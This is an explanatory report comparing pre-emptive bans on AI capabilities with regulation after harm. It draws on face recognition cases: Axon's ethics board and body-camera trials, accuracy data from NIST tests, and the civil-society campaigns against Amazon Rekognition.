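# Banning AI capabilities before products exist: what civil society demands have achieved, compared with regulation after harm

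## Pre-emptive bans and how to judge them

A pre-emptive ban forbids a technical capability before anyone sells it, or before many people use it. Most technology regulation comes later, when courts or legislatures respond to harm from a product already on sale. Since 2018, groups outside the AI industry have pressed for pre-emptive bans. Their demands range from a 2018 letter asking Axon, a maker of police body cameras, to keep live face recognition off its devices, to recent calls for red lines on the most capable general-purpose AI models. These demands all raise the practical question of whether it works better to forbid a capability before it reaches the market or to regulate it after someone has documented the harm.

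An outside coalition is a group of organizations that makes a joint public demand of a company or government and is independent of it. Such coalitions often ask for a capability red line, a rule that nobody may build, sell or use a given capability. A rule on how to use the capability, such as only with a warrant or only by trained staff, is weaker. A demand is pre-emptive if it comes before the product is on sale or in wide use. After-harm regulation covers the laws, settlements and bans that respond to documented injury from a product already in use.

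### When to act, and in what form

Banning a product before it exists takes nothing from customers and little from sellers, but supporters of the ban can argue only from forecasts. Between launch and wide use, there is a product to test, and few buyers depend on it yet. Once harm has occurred, the evidence is far better because there are victims, court files and error logs. By then, though, agencies have signed contracts and trained staff, and some will defend the product.

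The limit can be a company's promise, a moratorium, a statute or a treaty. A company can quickly promise not to sell something, but the promise binds nobody else. A moratorium, which a company or a legislature can adopt, is a ban with either an end date or a condition for lifting it. A statute or a treaty binds everyone within its reach, but it is slow to pass and usually slow to undo. Any of these limits can come before a product launches or after it causes harm. For example, a company may make its promise years before any launch, and a city council may pass a moratorium only after a wrongful arrest.

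### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard account of the timing problem comes from David Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980), which argued that society tends to have either the knowledge or the power to control a technology, but seldom both. Early on, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Later the need is plain, but change has become slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered the design and use of cars in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects are hard to foresee early because young technologies are still changing, and because their effects appear only as people deploy them, scale them up and build habits and businesses around them.

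Collingridge's remedy, in his 1980 book, is to prefer decisions that are reversible, correctable and flexible, because early decisions will often be wrong. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two similar remedies: keeping regulation agile enough to follow the evidence, or trying to predict how the future would unfold with and without a given rule.

This advice does not clearly favor either side. A follower of Collingridge might prefer a moratorium to a permanent treaty ban, because the treaty ban is hard to correct. But a product that thousands of agencies have bought is also hard to correct, and a city can lift a ban more easily than it can dismantle a camera network. The dilemma also matters less when the worrying effect is the product's purpose. Air pollution was a side effect of the cars people bought in 1908, but some cameras are made to identify passers-by, and people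 could argue about whether they wanted that before any such camera was on sale.

### The precautionary argument and its critics

Supporters of early bans often rely on the precautionary principle, a doctrine from environmental and public health law. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) defines the principle as supporting intervention before harm has fully materialized or science has settled the risk, and often requiring those who want to pursue a risky activity to prove its safety first. The article adds that in complex systems, where effects feed on themselves, each period of delay can multiply the eventual damage, as it does in an epidemic, whereas each early safeguard usually adds only its own burden. Waiting can therefore be orders of magnitude more harmful than acting too soon.

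That conclusion depends on the harm compounding, which supporters of a ban have to show for the product in question. Police technology spreads more slowly than a virus because it spreads contract by contract. Two papers still support a milder version of the point. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that deployment in high-stakes sectors can embed problems before anyone has recognized them, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

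Critics answer that early bans prevent benefits that nobody then gets to see. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* credits the technology with more than 2,100 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and domestic abuse. The figure counts arrests, not convictions, and officers would have found some of those people by other means. But if Parliament had banned the technology in advance, opponents of the ban would have had no such figure to cite.

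The other main criticism is that early rules target the wrong thing. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) faults the European Union's AI Act for relying on categories "that presume we can define and contain risk in advance". *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, cites early attempts to regulate cyber activities as examples of over-extension. A ban can also be too narrow. If it names one device, a supplier can put the same software on another, and if it covers only facial recognition, a supplier can identify people by gait or build instead. Waiting for the product at least lets drafters see what they need to describe.

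### How face recognition works

Many of the demands since 2018 concern face recognition, and the arguments about it depend on a few technical details. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these systems, describes the steps. Software finds a face in an image and aligns it. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. A second program compares two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner, the system treats the two images as the same person. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed matches.

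A one-to-one comparison checks a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate reads a passport. A one-to-many search looks for one face in a database of faces. If the operator sets the match threshold to zero, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, ranked by score, for a person to review. With a higher threshold, it returns only strong matches, and often none.

Retrospective face recognition searches a database for a face from a stored photo or video still, usually after a crime, and detectives commonly work from a ranked list of candidates. The software fills that list even when the culprit is not in the database. Grother notes that the algorithm's false alarm rate is then 100 percent, which leaves the human reviewer to reject every candidate. People compare unfamiliar faces poorly. Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a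 watch list of people the system is looking for. Officers cannot study a list of candidates for every pedestrian, so live systems raise an alert only when a match scores above a set threshold.

### How accuracy has changed

NIST reports two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of people in the database whom a search fails to find. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match.

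The most relevant test for live facial recognition uses video of people who move, look away and ignore the camera. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) tested 31 algorithms from 11 developers and compared the best results with those of 2015 on the same footage, allowing the same number of false positives. In concourse footage searched against a database of 48,000 people, the best algorithm of 2015 missed 35 percent of the people it should have found, while the best of 2024 missed 5 percent. In a public space, the miss rate fell from 26 percent to 1 percent. News footage remained difficult, with a miss rate of 20 percent, down from 62 percent. With long lenses and cooperative subjects, recognition was possible at 300 meters but became much less accurate from 650 meters.

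Face recognition on still images has improved unevenly, because the easy cases have little error left to remove. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk by a vendor's researcher, showed that accuracy on mugshots had barely changed in three years, while errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera had fallen by more than two-thirds. There is still some room for improvement. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, reported that its entry in NIST's latest one-to-many test made over 40 percent fewer errors on visa and border photos than its 2025 entry. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself among photos of 12 million other people, and algorithms ranked it first even when the search photo, taken ten years later, showed him in full profile. The remaining errors involve very poor images, long gaps in age between photos, children, injuries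 and twins.

False alerts are also more common for some groups than others. In Grother's results, one algorithm at a single fixed threshold falsely matched two different men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons if both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,600 if both were born in Vietnam. A police force that uses one threshold for a whole city therefore exposes some residents to more false alerts than others.

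### Ten thousand passers-by

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a live camera and 5 of them are on the watch list. If the system detects 80 percent of listed people and makes one false match per 1,000 faces, it will find about 4 of the 5 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 9,995 people. Roughly seven in ten alerts will be wrong, because false alerts increase with the size of the crowd and true alerts only with the number of listed people in it. If the false match rate fell to one in 10,000, the system would still find about 4 listed people but would wrongly flag only about 1 other person.

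Some London deployments have performed about as badly as the poorer of these systems, and others much better than the better one. The Independent's *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London* reports that cameras at Oxford Circus scanned 8,600 faces on February 27, 2020, and produced eight alerts, seven of them wrong. Officers questioned five innocent people. The Metropolitan Police's log of every deployment, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), records an estimated 41,000 faces and nine alerts at the same junction on February 12, 2026, with no false alerts. Even when the error rate is low, every alert can be false if few people on the watchlist pass by. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) describes a railway police pilot with this result.

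| Deployment | Faces scanned | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, one false match per 1,000 faces | 10,000 | 4 | 10 | 71% |
| Example, one false match per 10,000 faces | 10,000 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Oxford Circus, February 27, 2020 | 8,600 | 1 | 7 | 88% |
| Oxford Circus, February 12, 2026 | 41,000 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| London railway stations, reported June 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

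The police and their critics calculate the rate of false alerts differently. The police divide false alerts by all faces scanned, which gives a tiny percentage. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, objects that a person whom an officer has just stopped would care about the share of alerts that are wrong. London's record has improved by either measure. The Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts in a year among more than three million faces, and none led to an arrest. However, the police log does not record listed people who walked past undetected, so readers cannot tell how many misses the force accepts in exchange for fewer false alerts. Bias also remains in question. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of ten false alerts in an earlier count involved Black people, though the force called the imbalance statistically insignificant in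 so small a sample.

Better accuracy answers much of the objection that face recognition makes mistakes, but not the objection that it takes away anonymity, because a flawless system would still check 9,995 people to find 5. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the long-held view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, that face recognition is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". Big Brother Watch (2025) likewise called live face recognition a mass surveillance tool that could make London "feel like an open prison". The Metropolitan Police reply that a court has found their use of it lawful. Accuracy may also encourage wider scanning, since fewer mistakes make each deployment easier to defend. The watch list at Oxford Circus, for example, grew from almost 7,300 people in 2020 to 17,282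 in 2026.

People who object only to the software's errors should accept a moratorium that ends when it passes a test, but those who object to the loss of anonymity need a ban that remains even if it passes.

### Six measures

Six measures help to separate the effects of a ban, since its announcement shows little about them. The simplest is whether the addressee met the demand, judged by comparing the wording of the request with that of the answer. A coalition that asks for a permanent ban and receives a promise to wait has won part of what it wanted. The second measure, delay gained, is how much later the capability came into use than it would have without the limit. The third, coverage, is the share of suppliers, users and uses that the limit applies to. For instance, a ban on live recognition may still allow retrospective searches.

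Compliance means that those bound by the limit obey it, and someone has to check this through logs, audits or reporting. Durability is how long the limit lasts before it expires, a legislature repeals it, or a company abandons it. Displacement happens when the banned activity moves to another supplier, agency or place that the ban does not cover.

These measures can conflict. A company may keep a promise for ten years because it never had a product to sell, so the promise is durable but delays nothing. Police may comply fully with a city ban while a neighboring force runs the banned searches for them. The measures also apply to regulation after harm, but such rules come too late to delay the first injuries, and a fair comparison has to count the people harmed before the rules took effect.

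### Would the product have come anyway?

Delay gained is the hardest of the six to establish because it depends on what would have happened if nobody had made the demand. Outsiders rarely see a company's product plans, and the company has reasons to present a commercial decision as a matter of conscience or to say that it never planned the product.

In the NIST results, the best algorithm of 2015 missed a third of the people in a concourse, so a supplier that renounced live face recognition in the late 2010s may have given up something that did not yet work well enough to sell. In that case, the software's poor performance caused the delay, not the promise. Coalitions also tend to write to companies that have hinted at a product, which are more likely than average to launch one, or to companies whose managers seem open to persuasion, which are more likely to hold back.

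There is sometimes partial evidence of whether a ban kept a product off the market. Internal documents sometimes show that a company had finished a product but not released it. If a rival under no public pressure launches the same product, that suggests the market was ready. A rival that holds back proves little, because the same campaign may have deterred it too. The effect of after-harm rules is also hard to isolate, because lawsuits and bad publicity might have driven a harmful product off the market without any new law. The most useful evidence often comes when a limit ends. A launch soon afterwards suggests that the limit had been holding the product back, though better software or a new customer could also explain the timing.

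## Axon and face recognition on police body cameras, 2018 to 2026

In April 2018 Axon, the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States, appointed an outside board to advise it on the ethics of adding artificial intelligence to its products. On April 26, the day of the board's first meeting, more than 40 civil rights, technology and privacy groups sent it a letter, Fortune (2018) reported. They wanted the board to permanently rule out live face recognition on body cameras. Axon had no such product then. It first tried one with police officers in December 2025, in Edmonton, Canada.

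### The letter of April 2018

NPR's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) describes Axon's commercial motive for adding face recognition. Cameras were getting cheaper, so the company was turning to software that police forces pay for by subscription, and live face recognition could help sell it. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, said the feature was "under active consideration", according to Government Technology's *If Facial Recognition Comes to Body Cameras How Will Government Respond*, though the company had not yet built it.

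Upturn, a nonprofit that drafted the letter with the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and a Georgetown University privacy center, published the full text and a list of its 42 signatories. The signatories made four demands. First, the board should declare some products "categorically unethical to deploy", above all live face recognition on body cameras, which Axon "must not offer or enable". Second, the board had to give a central place to people from heavily policed neighborhoods, including survivors of imprisonment and police violence, or its work would have "no legitimacy". Third, Axon should restrict how customers used its products, for instance through contracts that let it withdraw a product from an agency that misused it. If no restriction would work, the board should advise against developing or selling the product. Fourth, the board should review all of Axon's digital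 products, including Evidence.com, the online archive where police forces store their footage.

The signatories argued for a categorical ban, saying that people would be less willing to speak and assemble, especially at protests, if any officer's camera could identify them. They also argued that the software would never be perfectly accurate, that its accuracy would probably vary by race and gender, and that a mistaken match could get someone killed. An alert might also lead an officer to overestimate the danger a person posed and use more force. They concluded that no policy or safeguard could reduce these risks enough to make the product marketable.

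Only the argument about errors depends on how well the software works. Protesters would have as much reason to stay home if the system never made a mistake, and an officer could still overreact to a correct match. Errors were the easiest part to measure, but the signatories' evidence for them was indirect. They cited a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender did worst on dark-skinned women. The signatories acknowledged in their letter that classifying gender is a much simpler task than recognizing a person.

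Smith responded within weeks, telling NPR that Axon agreed "philosophically" with the concerns but that it was "counterproductive to say that a technology is unethical and should never be developed". He argued that police need batons and guns even though some forces abuse them. On an August 2018 earnings call, he gave investors a different reason for holding back, saying that the technology was not yet accurate enough to support operational decisions, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Smith had therefore rejected a permanent ban and named accuracy as the obstacle ten months before the board published anything.

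### The board's report of June 2019

Axon's AI ethics board could advise the company but not bind it. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, civil liberties and policing. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each full meeting. Members signed agreements to keep unreleased products confidential. Axon had also invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, some because of those agreements. The board said it regretted their absence, printed their letter as an attachment and tried to address their concerns.

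Its method was to weigh benefits against costs for one use at a time. Members picked three uses that they expected to be relatively uncontroversial, and each turned out to be harder than it looked:

- An officer could identify a driver who had forgotten her license, sparing her a trip to the station. Nobody on the board knew how often that happened, though, and members doubted that a driver could freely refuse a scan during a police stop.
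- Cameras could look for missing people whose families had registered them. This was the most appealing case, but members questioned whether the police should hold the register.
- Cameras could look for a small number of people on a local "most wanted" list. The board saw benefits in finding the most violent offenders, but noted that most open warrants in the United States are for minor offenses and that the warrant databases show large racial disparities. A false match could also prime an officer for a hostile encounter with an innocent person.

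The board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It argued that vendors' claims of 99 percent accuracy meant little without details of distance, angle, lighting and movement, all of which are worse for a camera worn on an officer's chest than for one in a photo studio. It wanted "far greater accuracy" and equal performance across races, genders and other groups before anyone deployed the technology. Once the software met those conditions, the board would reconsider whether using it could ever be ethical.

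Besides accuracy, the board's conditions included evidence of real benefits and an open, democratic decision in any jurisdiction that wanted the technology. The board refused to endorse a system that police could customize completely, since they could soon be using a tool sold for finding violent fugitives to search for people with unpaid fines. It also called for legislation, because it did not trust companies to regulate themselves or courts to keep up.

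Another obstacle was that a camera's battery could not power continuous scanning through a whole shift, so officers would probably have to switch the feature on. The board saw this as an opportunity for Axon to require officers to record a reason or get a supervisor's approval first.

The board's main recommendation was that Axon commit to not developing "face matching", software that identifies a face by comparing it with a database, for body cameras or for Evidence.com. This went further than the letter's first demand in one respect, because a ban on matching in Evidence.com would also have prevented searches of stored footage. But the board wanted a ban that it could reconsider, rather than the permanent one the letter's signatories had wanted. Under the recommendation, Axon could continue developing software that only detects a face or follows it through a video. The board supported Axon's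 use of this work to blur bystanders in footage before release, but noted that engineers could later apply what they learned to other uses.

### "At this time"

Axon replied the same month. In a statement quoted by the news site Complex, Smith cited "serious ethical concerns" and technological limits, and said Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time".

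The board had asked Axon not to develop the technology, but Smith promised only not to sell it. The promise covered body cameras but not Evidence.com. It had no end date and no test for when "this time" was over. TechYes' *Axon taser facial recognition ban ethics board recommendation* noted that the decision fell short of the board's advice and that Axon would continue its research.

Several organizations nevertheless described the promise as firmer than it was. The ACLU of Northern California called it a ban in the title of its statement, *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*. The Policing Project's headline, *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*, gave no time limit, but the text below it quoted a more careful statement from Barry Friedman, the New York University law professor who founded the project and sat on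 the board. Friedman said police should not use the technology "until we address and mitigate these challenges", meaning accuracy and bias. The project's later page, *Axon AI Ethics Board*, says Axon agreed not to proceed "given the current state of the technology".

Within fourteen months, the coalition's demand that Axon never put face recognition on body cameras had become a commitment by Axon not to do so yet. The commitment left out the arguments about protest and police force, which would not weaken with time. It rested mostly on concerns about accuracy, which grew weaker as the software improved. The coalition had feared face recognition even if it worked, but Axon had promised nothing about a product that worked.

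### Why Axon held back

The state of the technology probably explains most of Axon's decision in 2019, since the company gave up little by waiting. Smith had already told investors that the software was not good enough, and Axon told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. The camera's battery could not support continuous scanning. Miss rates in NIST's 2015 tests had been high even with fixed cameras, whose footage is easier to match than footage from a moving officer's camera.

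The board still had some influence. Axon cited its recommendation, and the members later listed the absence of face recognition from Axon's products among their achievements. They had an interest in believing they had influenced the company, and no internal document has come out that would settle whether they did. More certainly, the board turned the chief executive's remark on an earnings call into a public commitment with published reasons. When Axon changed course in 2025, Smith had to explain why those reasons no longer applied.

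The coalition's influence is harder to trace because it acted mostly through the board. The board's report repeats the letter's warning that an alert could prime an officer for a confrontation. But the board distanced itself from those who wanted complete bans, and complained that the opposing sides had not engaged with each other enough. When Axon made its promise, California's legislature was also considering a bill to prohibit face recognition on police body cameras, sponsored by the ACLU, a member of the coalition. A company gives up less by making a voluntary promise when the law may soon require the same thing, and the promise may help persuade legislators that no law is needed. In a statement quoted by EFF, a digital rights group that signed the 2018 letter, Axon stressed that technology moves "much faster than legislative bodies and courts can respond", and presented restraint by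 companies as the answer.

Outside pressure led Axon to make its delay public and gave it reasons for the delay, but there is little evidence that it stopped a product that was ready in 2019. The pressure may have mattered more in the early 2020s, when the software was improving and Axon was still testing it in the lab.

### The Taser drone and the end of the board

The board collapsed over a different product, drones armed with Tasers. On June 2, 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced that Axon would develop the drones and station them in schools and public places, with surveillance cameras streaming live video. A few weeks earlier, the board had voted 8 to 4 against a much narrower plan, a pilot in which police would fly such a drone only when it might let them avoid firing a gun.

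The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) appeared on June 6. The signatories wrote that they had pleaded with Axon to pull back, that the company had ignored its commitment to consult them, and that they had warned it for years against live, persistent surveillance. Nine people resigned. The statement carries nine names, and Henriquez (2022) lists the same nine in *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans to build taser-equipped*, although the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, published in December 2025, counts only Friedman and seven others. Balsamo (2022) reported in *Company halts plans for Taser drone after 9 members of its ethics* that Axon halted the drone project the day the statement appeared.

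In September 2022 Axon introduced the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of academics and community leaders, to replace its ethics board. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that an Axon executive vice president led the council and that the old board's reports had disappeared from the company's website. Axon calls the council independent and says in *Our commitment to responsible innovation* that it examines a limited number of early-stage products each year. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine board members who resigned, told The Markup that ethics is good but that "law needs to be a backstop".

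In 2019 the board said it would reconsider face recognition once the software was accurate and fair enough. After the resignations in June 2022, Axon alone decided whether the software met that standard.

### The Edmonton trial

On December 2, 2025, Axon and the Edmonton Police Service announced that about 50 officers would wear cameras with face recognition, in daylight only, until the end of the month. Edmonton, the capital of Alberta, has just over a million people. Its police were already searching mugshots with software from another supplier, NEC, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition*. Alberta had made body cameras mandatory for its police forces in 2023 to make officers more accountable.

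The Associated Press reported that Kurt Martin, the acting superintendent in charge, described two watch lists at a press conference on December 2. One listed 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as violent, armed, likely to escape or otherwise high-risk. The other listed 724 people with at least one warrant for a serious crime. Together the lists had up to seven names for every thousand residents, far more than the "small subset" that the ethics board had imagined in 2019. Edmonton did exclude minor warrants, which had been one of the board's main worries.

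The officers' cameras captured faces while recording, the software compared those faces with the lists, and trained staff examined possible matches later at the station. The officers received no alerts. Martin said officers were to record during investigations and calls, not while walking through a crowd.

Because officers received no alerts, the trial fell between live and retrospective face recognition. Like a live system, it checked whoever was in front of the camera against a watch list. But no officer could draw a weapon because of a match, so the trial avoided the danger that had most worried the coalition in 2018. It also could not show how officers would behave if they received alerts. Martin described alerts as a possible later use, in which an officer could learn that someone dangerous was nearby and call for help.

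Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, objected at once. The police had to send her office a privacy impact assessment, which sets out what personal data a project collects and how it protects them. Her office received it on the afternoon of the announcement, according to an Edmonton Journal report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*, and warned that it might not finish its review before the trial ended. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that McLeod believed the police needed her approval before starting. The police replied that the law required them only to submit the assessment.

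Much of what the public knows about the trial emerged four months later, when CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026) reported on internal records. They identified the supplier of the face recognition model, which Axon had declined to name in December, as the Israeli firm Corsight AI. CBC noted that Corsight's technology had reportedly been part of mass surveillance in Gaza. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, a "critical fault" disclosed in the records stopped all matching for a week in a trial meant to last about four, and the police asked for three more weeks in January. It is unclear whether they got them. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) adds that the records raised privacy concerns, including wording that could allow the sharing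 of sensitive data.

The choice of supplier matters for the board's earlier condition of equal performance. Essex Police in England had paused their use of Corsight's model after an initial assessment indicated possible demographic bias. The British Standards Institution has since given Corsight a performance mark, following an independent assessment.

The trial's legality is also in dispute. In their own assessment, the police acknowledged that Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms limits the collection of biometric data, but argued that strict controls would make the cameras lawful. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and a former lawyer in Canada's justice system, saw no legal basis for the trial. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she calls it probably "the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program"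 she has observed in Canada. Ben Henderson, chair of the Edmonton Police Commission, the force's civilian overseer, disagreed with her about the law. He said the commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 and had not objected because it was only a test to collect data.

### Smith's case, Friedman's objections and Motorola's position

On the day of the announcement, Smith (2025) set out Axon's reasons in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*. He describes the 2019 decision as a pause, with Axon the first in its industry "to say: not yet". Since then, he argues, the software has become much more accurate, rules for oversight have become clearer, and police still want the tool. He cites a Pew survey in which 78 percent of American adults thought face recognition could help find missing people and 74 percent thought it could help solve crimes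 faster. People already encounter it in phones, airports and stadiums, so he considers the remaining question to be how to use it well.

Smith justifies the field trial by saying that laboratory work cannot show how the system performs on real officers or which safeguards they need. He calls the Edmonton trial "early-stage field research", not a launch. He writes that Axon sets the system to avoid false matches, even if it then misses some people on the list, and that it discards faces that resemble nobody on the list and has a person check every possible match. He says the standards will become stricter as the system gets closer to giving officers real-time alerts. Axon chose a place outside the United States where police use was already growing, and Smith expects the lessons to inform later trials, including American ones.

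This only partly addresses the board's 2019 report. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle affect every face recognition system and can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, so by the company's own account, the equal performance the board had required was not yet assured. Each police agency would also draw up its own watch list, though the board had wanted communities to share in that decision.

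Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot "is a great idea" but needs transparency and accountability, and he saw neither in Edmonton. He wanted Axon to publish the evaluations behind its claim of better accuracy, and independent scientists to test the system. He also wanted evidence of a clear benefit, since the costs and risks were real. Above all, he said that Axon had simply "found an agency willing to go ahead" when elected legislators should have debated the technology first, because the decision belongs to neither the police nor their suppliers.

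The privacy assessment arrived on launch day, and the public learned the supplier's name from records that journalists obtained. Smith could reply that a trial has to come before there is any evidence to debate. That would justify a small test, but it does not explain the timing of the assessment or why the public learned the supplier's name that way.

Axon's closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, has taken a different approach. It told the Associated Press that it too can add face recognition to body cameras, but has "intentionally abstained from deploying this feature for proactive identification". It cited its ethical principles and did not rule out changing its position. The statement suggests that by late 2025 technical limits were no longer the only barrier to face recognition on body cameras. Competition could make Motorola's restraint hard to sustain. The company had lost a Royal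 Canadian Mounted Police body camera contract to Axon the year before, and if police forces start asking for face recognition, a supplier that withholds it risks losing more bids.

### After the trial

Before the trial began, the police said that the commission and a committee of senior officers would review the results and consider further testing in 2026, according to the Municipal Information Network (2025). In April 2026 Henderson still expected a report from the police before they took any further step, and McLeod's review was still open. Neither the results nor her conclusion appears to have become public since, so it is not known how many matches the system made, how many were wrong, or whether the errors affected some groups more than others.

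On October 24, 2026, Axon (2026) announced the Body 5, a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and a battery that lasts 20 percent longer. The Pro version can read a driver's license through an extra lens and check it for warrants within seconds. A new feature detects a possible conflict while an officer is recording and alerts a colleague, who can watch the live video. The announcement does not mention face recognition, and Axon has published no date for a trial in the United States. But it advertises the camera as powerful enough to run AI tools that do not exist yet, and the hardware limits that helped keep face recognition off body cameras in 2019 are easing.

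## Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google: company limits on selling face recognition

Amazon was already selling face recognition to the police when a coalition first asked it to stop. On May 22, 2018, less than four weeks after the letter to Axon's board, 41 organizations wrote to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and chief executive, about Rekognition, a cloud service that finds and compares faces in customers' photos and video. The product was still new, and few police forces used it. In December 2018, Google promised to hold back a similar product. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits within four days of one another.

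### The campaign against Rekognition

In a letter published by the ACLU of Northern California (2018), the signatories asked Amazon to "take Rekognition off the table for governments". The demand covered every public agency, from county sheriffs to immigration authorities, and searches of stored photos as well as live video. The signatories based much of their case on Amazon's own advertising. The company had promoted Rekognition as able to search tens of millions of faces in real time, follow a person through footage and pick out everyone in a crowded public place, and had suggested using it with police body cameras. Records that ACLU affiliates obtained in three states showed that Amazon had also offered government customers free consulting and signed a secrecy agreement with one police customer.

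Police use was small. Amazon's best-documented police customer was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which searched for suspects as many as 20 times a day, according to Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018). Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reports more than 1,000 searches in a year by over 150 officers, who credited the software with dozens of arrests. Orlando, Florida, piloted Amazon's live face recognition system.

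Investors and employees soon joined the campaign. On June 18, 2018, the ACLU delivered a petition with 150,000 signatures to Amazon's headquarters, and 19 investor groups warned Bezos that Rekognition could hurt the share price. Three days later, employees wrote that they "refuse to contribute to tools that violate human rights". Over 100 employees signed, according to Privacy SOS, and more than 400 had signed by January 2019, according to the ACLU (2019).

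Amazon's managers defended the sales. Khalili's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech* reports that Andy Jassy, then head of the company's cloud division, AWS, told employees he felt positive about the value of the service to all customers, including police. Bezos accepted that people might put Amazon's products to "bad uses" but expected society to develop an "immune response". This is the argument for regulating after harm. The coalition called it "wholly irresponsible" because the people harmed while society learned would mostly come from groups that the police already watched closely.

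### Gender Shades

The campaign relied on two studies for its evidence of error. The letter to Axon's board had already cited the first, *Gender Shades* by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), which tested software that labels a face as male or female. Existing test photos showed mostly light-skinned people, so the researchers built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves. They ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

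| Error rate in labeling gender | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

On its own, Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.3 percent would have hidden most of the differences between groups. Photo quality might have explained these differences, since the European portraits tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits. These were uniform in quality and included both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, and darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru expected ordinary snapshots to produce more errors than these posed portraits.

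The study was of limited use in the argument about policing because it did not include Amazon or test whether software could recognize individuals. A follow-up audit in August 2018 included Amazon's Rekognition and found an error rate of 31 percent for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men. NIST helped to address the lack of recognition tests in 2019, when it tested 189 algorithms on one-to-one comparisons. It found false matches 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

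The three companies in the original study had meanwhile released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Public embarrassment had evidently pushed the companies to improve their products. The lower error rates also weakened the argument that the products were too inaccurate to sell to police.

### The test on members of Congress

The second study did test face matching, using Amazon's Rekognition. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a $12.33 test in which the ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into the software and searched them for every sitting member of the House and Senate. It wrongly matched 28 members, about one in twenty. People of color made up a fifth of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the false matches, so roughly one in ten of them were falsely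 matched, compared with one in 25 of their white colleagues.

Those numbers are small, and bias in the software is not the only possible cause of the gap. A search is more likely to return a false match when the database holds many people who resemble the person searched for, so the racial makeup of the arrest photos may have contributed. But police databases may have the same makeup, and then the people searched for would face the same higher risk whatever its cause.

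Amazon objected to the match threshold, which the ACLU had left at the default of 80 percent. On the day the results came out, Amazon said it advised police to use at least 95 percent, and a day later it said 99, as the ACLU (2018) pointed out. The objection is partly fair, because Snow reported results only at the default. But Amazon had chosen that default, and in 2017 it published instructions, written with Washington County, that set the threshold at 85 percent.

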